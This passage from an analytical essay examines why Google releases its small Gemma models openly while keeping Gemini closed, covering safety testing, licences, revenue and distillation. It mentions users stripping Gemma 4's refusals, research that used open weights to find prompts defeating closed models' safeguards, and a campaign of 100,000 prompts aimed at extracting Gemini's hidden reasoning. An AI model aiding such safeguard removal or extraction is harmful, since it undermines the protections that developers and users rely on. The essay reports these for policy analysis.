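Gemma 4's low rate is consistent with Google's claim that content safety improved, although the models differ in size as well as generation. The improvement was uneven. The rate for cybercrime fell from 83.3% in Gemma 3 to 1.9% in Gemma 4, and Gemma 4 gave no harmful answers about chemical and biological weapons. For misinformation, its rate still averaged 52.8% and varied widely between runs.

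These refusals are only weak protection in an open model, because users can remove them, as Weidmann did with Gemma 4. The danger then depends on how much the model knows and can do. The study did not test this, so a model that refused every request would get the same score as one that had nothing dangerous to say.

Other open developers publish more about their tests for dangerous capabilities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open model with 501 billion parameters, has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. It also covers an independent cyber evaluation by the security company Irregular. A much larger model needs more testing than Gemma 4, but Google has more resources than Reflection AI and already runs such tests on Gemini.

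### The argument from larger open models

The Gemma Team repeated its "negligible effect" argument from Gemma 1 in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, this time pointing to larger and more powerful open models. The argument concerns added risk, which is the expected harm if Google releases the model minus the expected harm if it does not.

There is a good case for judging a release by how much risk it adds to that from models already available. Someone who wants help with an attack can use the best model available, so adding a weaker one changes nothing. Withholding Gemma would then deprive honest users of a useful model without hindering attackers, who would still have the stronger models because nobody can recall their weights. A standard based only on a model's own abilities might block releases that make no difference to anyone's safety.

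But attackers may consider whether they can run a model privately as well as how capable it is. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest open model when Gemma 3 came out, has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it needs nine accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An attacker could rent access to it, but the company running it might notice the misuse. Gemma 3 27B runs privately on a single accelerator, which could make it useful to attackers who cannot run R1.

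Google also published little evidence for the comparison. The Gemma 2 hacking results cover two closed Gemini models and CodeGemma, a smaller Gemma model for programming that solved 12 of the 76 InterCode-CTF challenges, but none of the larger open models on which the argument depends. In Google's Gemma 3 report, only one open model, DeepSeek-R1, has a higher Arena score than the 27B model. Arena votes are a poor measure of danger, but Google offered no better one. Google presented Gemma 3 as better than almost every open model while arguing that it added no risk because better open models existed.

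Wallace and colleagues provided this missing kind of evidence for gpt-oss by comparing it with other open models as well as closed ones. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public. OpenAI released it anyway, so even when a release is judged by the risk it adds, someone must still decide how much added risk is acceptable.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten releases each raised the risk by 2%, it would rise by about 22% in total, although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. A model that is weaker than existing ones in every respect, and no easier to run, would not add to the risk. Gemma models have usually been easier to run than the larger models they were compared with, so they do not clearly meet these conditions.

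Google left the argument out of the Gemma 4 report, even though the argument's premise had become more plausible. By June 2026, several larger open models outranked Gemma 4 31B, so Gemma 4 probably added little risk from attackers with enough hardware to run those models. For attackers with a single graphics card, the relevant comparison is with other small models such as Qwen3.5 27B, but Google has not published a comparison of their dangerous capabilities.

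## Licences, revenue and Google's stated reasons

Google has not published the tests that would show how far concerns about danger influenced its decisions about Gemma 4, but its executives and policy staff have discussed open models several times since 2024. Their early statements were mostly about safety. In 2026 they have talked more about computing power, phones and what developers want.

### Safety reasons from 2024 and 2025

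Google gave its fullest account of its reasons on 27 March 2024, five weeks after releasing Gemma 1. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, had asked for views on models with public weights. Google wrote in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) that some future models might need a "presumption against the open release of their weights", for example because they could speed up the development of hacking tools. It did not consider the models of the time inherently dangerous, but it wanted caution because it expected rapid progress.

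Google also suggested a possible industry guideline for a developer's most capable models. The developer would first offer them through an API "for an extended period of time" and would consider publishing the weights only if no major safety incidents occurred. Google did not promise to follow this guideline. It has since put now-retired models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash through something like that trial period, but has not published their weights.

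Google said it held open models to a higher standard than closed ones because it can do less about misuse after an open release. For Gemma 1, it fine-tuned a base model to behave as harmfully as possible, then tested it for weapons knowledge, hacking and self-replication, and found nothing of concern. Tris Warkentin, the Gemma product director, told Kahn in February 2024 that Google had tested Gemma's safety more extensively than Gemini's. But a year later, Google reported running fewer dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 3 than on its strongest models, saying that Gemma 3 was weaker.

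Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that laboratories might openly publish only models that are about a year behind the frontier, because nobody can recall an open model. He thought that Google DeepMind would probably take this approach and that it was already doing roughly that with Gemma.

Gemma 4 31B trailed Google's closed models by about nine months on two benchmarks, which is close to the suggested lag. But such a lag could arise without any rule. In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis estimated that very small models gain the abilities of a leading model within six months to a year (StationLM's transcript, *How to Build the Future*, 2026). If he is right, a company that published every small model as soon as it was ready would also be six months to a year behind. There would be better evidence for a rule if Google held back a finished small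 model until a year had passed, or published a large Gemini model once it was old enough. Google has not announced either.

In the 2024 interview, Hassabis also expected openness to become dangerous within two to four years, as AI systems began to act more independently. In February 2025, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he called Google a "huge proponent" of open source, but asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing general-purpose technology. He said companies would build powerful agents because they are useful, and that these would be more dangerous in the wrong hands. Google released Gemma 4, which it advertised for building agents, at the start of the period Hassabis had warned about. It may have judged that a 31B agent was still too weak to be dangerous, but it has not published the evidence for that judgement.

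In 2024 Kahn raised another safety problem, that the similarities between Gemma and Gemini might make it easier for attackers to get around Gemini's safeguards. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had shown the year before that attackers could use an open model's weights to find prompts that also defeated the safeguards of closed models. Publishing the weights of a current Gemini model would make such attacks easier still, since attackers could practise on an exact copy of the paid service. This is a good reason to keep a model closed while Google sells it, but a much weaker one after Google retires it.

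### Computing power and phones

Hassabis gave different reasons on 29 April 2026, when an interviewer asked him about Gemma 4. He said that no company has enough spare computing power to build two frontier models at maximum size, and that talent is limited too. He had made a similar point about why Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects.

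This explains why Google doesn't train a second giant model just to give it away, but not why Gemini is closed, since Google could publish the weights of a model it has already trained. The argument works only if Google has already decided, for some other reason, that its open and closed models must be different.

Google wants small models for Android phones, glasses and robots, and Hassabis said it was best to make these open because "they're vulnerable anyway once you put them out on the surfaces". Someone can extract the weights from a device, so Google gives up little by publishing them. Google had already warned in its 2024 submission that people might steal proprietary models that run on devices. Hassabis said Google had therefore decided to unify its open and on-device models at "nano size". As a result, Gemma 4 is the foundation for the next Gemini Nano, according to *Announcing Gemma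 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026).

The vulnerability argument fits E2B and E4B well. It doesn't explain why Google opened the 26B and 31B models, which are too large for phones, or why Google still forbids developers from extracting Nano.

Gemma's developers talk mostly about usefulness. In the May 2026 interview *Google DeepMind on Gemma, AI Studio & the Future of AI*, Sanseviero and Bailey (2026) said that Google wanted to improve Gemma's ability to act as an agent while "constraining within the same size". Omar Sanseviero, who leads developer experience at Google DeepMind, said people should not need many graphics processors to run Gemma at home. This repeats the hardware explanation, and Sanseviero presented the size limit as a continuing choice.

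Google's staff also recommend Gemini to people who want the best model. Sanseviero (2026), in *Gemma, DeepMind's Family of Open Models*, a talk given a week after the Gemma 4 release, advised developers to use Gemini or another API model for maximum intelligence. In an undated talk, *Google Gemma and Open Source AI Models*, Google DeepMind vice president Clement Farabet similarly recommended Gemini for complex reasoning in the cloud and Gemma for devices and customisation. According to the published chapter summaries, he added that Gemma's abilities are often distilled from more advanced Gemini models. This identifies the teacher more directly than the Gemma reports do, though the summaries may not preserve his exact words.

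Hassabis said that Chinese models were leading in open source and that Western alternatives were important. That reason would favour larger open models, and a company that cared only about it would publish the strongest model it could.

### Three sets of terms

Google's terms for Gemma have become much looser, while those for Gemini still protect it from competitors.

| | Gemma 1 to Gemma 3n | Gemma 4 | Gemini API |
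|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Google's own licence | Apache 2.0 | Google's service terms |
| Access to weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prohibited uses | Google's list, plus illegal uses | None in the licence | Several, including building competing models |
| Google can end a user's rights for misuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training another model on the output | Allowed, but a model trained to imitate Gemma falls under the same terms | Allowed | Not allowed for competing models |

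The older Gemma models come under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which Google last changed the day before it released Gemma 4. The terms forbid the uses on a separate list. If users break the terms, Google can end their rights, and they must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although it has no practical way to do this on a private, offline machine.

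These terms could cause trouble even for businesses that had no interest in misusing Gemma. Anyone who shared a modified Gemma had to bind the next user to the same restrictions, so a company that built a product on Gemma had to write Google's rules into its own contracts. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also allowed Google to update the list of prohibited uses.

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that company lawyers already know. It lets people use, change and sell the model if they keep the required notices and mark any files they change. The permission is permanent, except that users who sue over patents in the model can lose their patent rights to it. Laws against hacking or fraud still apply, but Google has no contract of its own to enforce against users who break them.

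Gemini's terms are stricter because they also protect Google's business. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers from developing models that compete with the service, or trying to extract or replicate any part of it. According to ConductAtlas, these bans were still in force in May 2026.

### Why the use restrictions disappeared

In 2024, Google presented Gemma's licence as a safety measure. It told the US government that it had placed limits on Gemma's openness, "including the use of a custom license", to reduce harmful uses. Jeanine Banks, Google's head of developer relations, told Kahn that the terms prohibited nefarious uses and that this was one reason Google called Gemma "open" rather than "open source". Google dropped the licence for Gemma 4, even though that model could help a criminal much more than Gemma 1 could, which suggests that the licence was not an important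 safeguard.

In its launch announcement, Google said it changed the licence in response to user feedback and did not want restrictive barriers. On its open-source blog the same day, Google listed the benefits as freedom to modify the models, control over where they run and clear legal terms. Google does not explain in either post why the old restrictions were no longer necessary for safety.

Google may have dropped the old terms partly because they had never done much to prevent misuse. It had acknowledged in 2024 that it is difficult to stop bad actors from fine-tuning an open model, even with a policy against misuse. A licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack, but honest companies do read licences, so the old terms mainly discouraged the users Google wanted. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) makes this point and calls the new licence the launch's most important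 commercial signal because the old terms had prevented some business uses.

Google was also competing with models that already had standard licences. OpenAI had released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and Alibaba used the same licence for many of its Qwen models. The EU's exemptions for open-source models may have been a further incentive, but Google does not mention them in its posts.

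Google left its older models under the old terms, so Gemma 1 7B still has a list of prohibited uses, while the far more capable Gemma 4 31B does not. If Google had set the restrictions according to danger, the more capable model would have the stricter terms. The change is good evidence that Google no longer relies on the licence for safety, but weaker evidence about whether it considers safety when deciding which weights to publish.

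### Gemma on Google's own servers

The Apache 2.0 licence gives people freedom only with their own copies of Gemma. In the Google forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, Dawid_M asked about building tools with Gemma through a key for AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models and building with them. The reply was that Google's API terms and its prohibited-use policy applied. A developer could avoid those terms by downloading the same model.

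Around the start of November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, where it hosted the model, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. She said Gemma had produced a false story accusing her of sexual misconduct. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for answering factual questions. Developers could still use the model through the API, and anyone could still download the weights.

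Gemma 3 was weak at factual recall, and removing it from the website kept casual visitors from relying on it for facts. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded. By April 2026, Google was offering the two largest Gemma 4 models in AI Studio.

In 2024, Google listed damage to a company's reputation from misuse among the business risks of open models. Closed models carry the same risk, but Google can correct them.

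### What Gemini earns

In 2025, Google sold Gemini subscriptions at $19.99 a month for AI Pro and $249.99 for AI Ultra, which included its strongest models. Developers pay per token through the API, and larger businesses buy access through Google Cloud. Gemini also powers features in Search, Maps and YouTube. In January 2026, however, Hassabis said Google had "no plans" to put ads in the Gemini assistant itself, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026).

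Gemini's revenue is hard to estimate because Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not report it separately in 2025. Alphabet's total revenue in the third quarter of that year was $102.3 billion, including $15.2 billion from Google Cloud. The cloud figure is a poor guide to Gemini's revenue because it also covers storage, ordinary computing and office software.

Usage figures are easier to find. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. Many of them use the free version, so the figure measures Gemini's reach better than its revenue.

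Google would lose little from customers who ran Gemma themselves instead of using its cheapest Gemini models. In March 2026, it charged 25 cents per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If a business could rent an accelerator for $3 an hour, the $72 it spent each day would buy 288 million Flash-Lite input tokens. Gemma would save it money only if it processed more than that, or about 3,300 tokens a second all day. At the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite price of 10 cents per million, it would have to process more than 720 million tokens a day.

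Output tokens cost more, so a business whose application generates a lot of text would break even sooner. A hosting company can keep an accelerator busy by sharing it among many customers, and might therefore undercut Google. This makes cheap hosted copies a greater threat to Gemini's sales than customers with their own machines. The threat would be much greater if Google published a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google charges far more for Pro than for Flash-Lite.

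### What Gemma brings to Google

Gemma took more than two years to reach 500 million downloads, the total Sanseviero reported a week after the Gemma 4 release. It then reached a billion in about four and a half months. Gemma 4 alone passed 100 million downloads in its first six weeks, according to Sanseviero. The new licence may have helped, but Google improved the models at the same time, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

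Gemma started well behind its main rival, Meta's Llama. aggregoctt's *Google’s Gemma AI models surpass 150M downloads*, a repost of a 2025 news story, compares Gemma's total with 1.2 billion for Llama. In The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*, a Google engineer points out that Gemma's total excludes copies built into Android and Chrome.

Google earns nothing directly from Gemma downloads, but it hopes to sell other products to the people who use the models. In its launch announcement for Gemma 4, it recommends Google Cloud to developers who need more computing power than they have. Warkentin told Kahn in 2024 that moving data between clouds causes delays and errors, which gives developers who combine open and paid models a reason to run them all in one place.

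Paige Bailey, who works on developer products at Google DeepMind, gave an example of such a combination in the May 2026 interview. Gemini might divide a task into 50 steps, send 30 to Gemma and 10 to ordinary software, and handle the 10 hardest itself. Google would then charge Gemini prices for only a fifth of the steps, but it could still make more money if the lower total cost led customers to automate many more tasks. This plan requires an open model that is good at routine work and a closed one that is clearly better at hard work, which is close to the division Google has chosen.

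Gemma also reaches users who could not easily use Gemini. Farabet and Lacombe report that NASA and two companies run it in orbit to analyse images there and save scarce transmission capacity. India's National Health Authority uses Gemma 4 to convert medical reports to a standard format in an app with over 100 million downloads. Google gains influence and experience from such projects, and would probably have earned little by offering these users only a paid API.

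### Protecting Gemini from copying

Keeping the weights private does not fully protect a model, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, reports frequent attempts by companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini's abilities this way. Google calls this a form of intellectual property theft.

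The attackers especially want Gemini's reasoning. Google normally shows users a summary instead of the full reasoning trace, since a student model trained on full traces would learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. In one campaign, attackers sent over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's language. The range of questions suggested they wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the traces.

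A hundred thousand prompts is only about twice the limit for one customer of Google's own distillation service. Google also says it has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse, though it does not explain how they work.

Gemma 4 has no such protection. In thinking mode, it writes its reasoning on the user's own machine, so the user can read and save every token, and the licence lets anyone train a competing model on that reasoning. Google gives away a thinking model and its complete traces, but not the traces of its best models.

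The Threat Intelligence Group mostly treats copying a model through distillation as a commercial problem. It says these attacks mainly threaten model developers and service providers and do not usually put ordinary users at risk. It mentions one safety concern, that someone might copy a model's programming ability into a system without safeguards. Even so, Google's efforts to stop distillation are some of the clearest evidence that it keeps Gemini closed partly to protect its lead over competitors.

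This could also explain why Google does not publish retired Gemini models. They no longer bring in money, but their weights could reveal design choices that Google still uses. Google told the US government in 2024 that opening a model increases the risk of leaking intellectual property, and that people can easily extract training data from open models. Google can decide before training a Gemma model what to reveal, but an old Gemini model might contain data or methods that Google never meant to share.

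### Other developers' choices

If sales determine which models stay closed, companies that depend on selling access to their best model should keep it closed, and companies that earn their money elsewhere should be freer to release theirs openly.

Meta fitted this pattern in 2024, when it earned nearly all its revenue from advertising and published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. Meta (2024), answering the same government request as Google, argued that the wide availability of American open models served the national interest. A year later, Meta still devoted most of another submission to arguing for open release, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Google also earned most of its revenue from advertising, but unlike Meta it had a large cloud business that sold access to its models.

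OpenAI also fits the pattern. It depends on subscriptions and API sales, and its open model, gpt-oss, was weaker than its closed model o3. But OpenAI also gave safety reasons for caution, so its behaviour doesn't show whether revenue or safety mattered more.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the clearest exception. It sells access to its models through an API, yet it published the weights of V4 Pro. Few customers can run such a large model themselves, though rival hosting companies can. A company still trying to win users may also gain more from attention and trust than it loses in sales. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, has behaved more like Google. In 2025 it published many Qwen models but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

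Selling a flagship model therefore doesn't reliably predict that a company will keep it closed. The size of the business that an open release would put at risk may be a better predictor, but this comparison covers only a few companies, and they also differ in their access to chips, their governments and their views on safety.

### Objections to the commercial explanation

Google can afford to give Gemini away more easily than most of its competitors can afford to give away their own models. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) contrasts Google DeepMind, whose parent company is very profitable, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still have to find the money to keep operating. If Google does not need Gemini's revenue to survive, protecting that revenue may seem a weak motive for keeping Gemini closed.

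Even a rich company can want to protect a growing business. Gemini is also worth more to Google than its API sales, because it improves Search, Android and Google's other products. If Google published its best model, Microsoft and Apple could put the same model into their own products without paying for its development.

Gemma 4's strength against the cheap Gemini models is harder to reconcile with the commercial explanation, especially as the new licence makes it easier for other companies to host Gemma and compete with those models. Google may accept some competition with its cheapest models in return for more users.

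None of the Google executives quoted here said that the company keeps Gemini closed to protect sales. This is only weak evidence against a commercial motive, because companies have little reason to advertise one, and Google did name leaks of intellectual property as a business risk of openness. Hassabis's safety concerns deserve some weight because he voiced them before Gemini models began to reach Google's alert thresholds in 2025. Google could hold those concerns sincerely and still profit from keeping the models closed.
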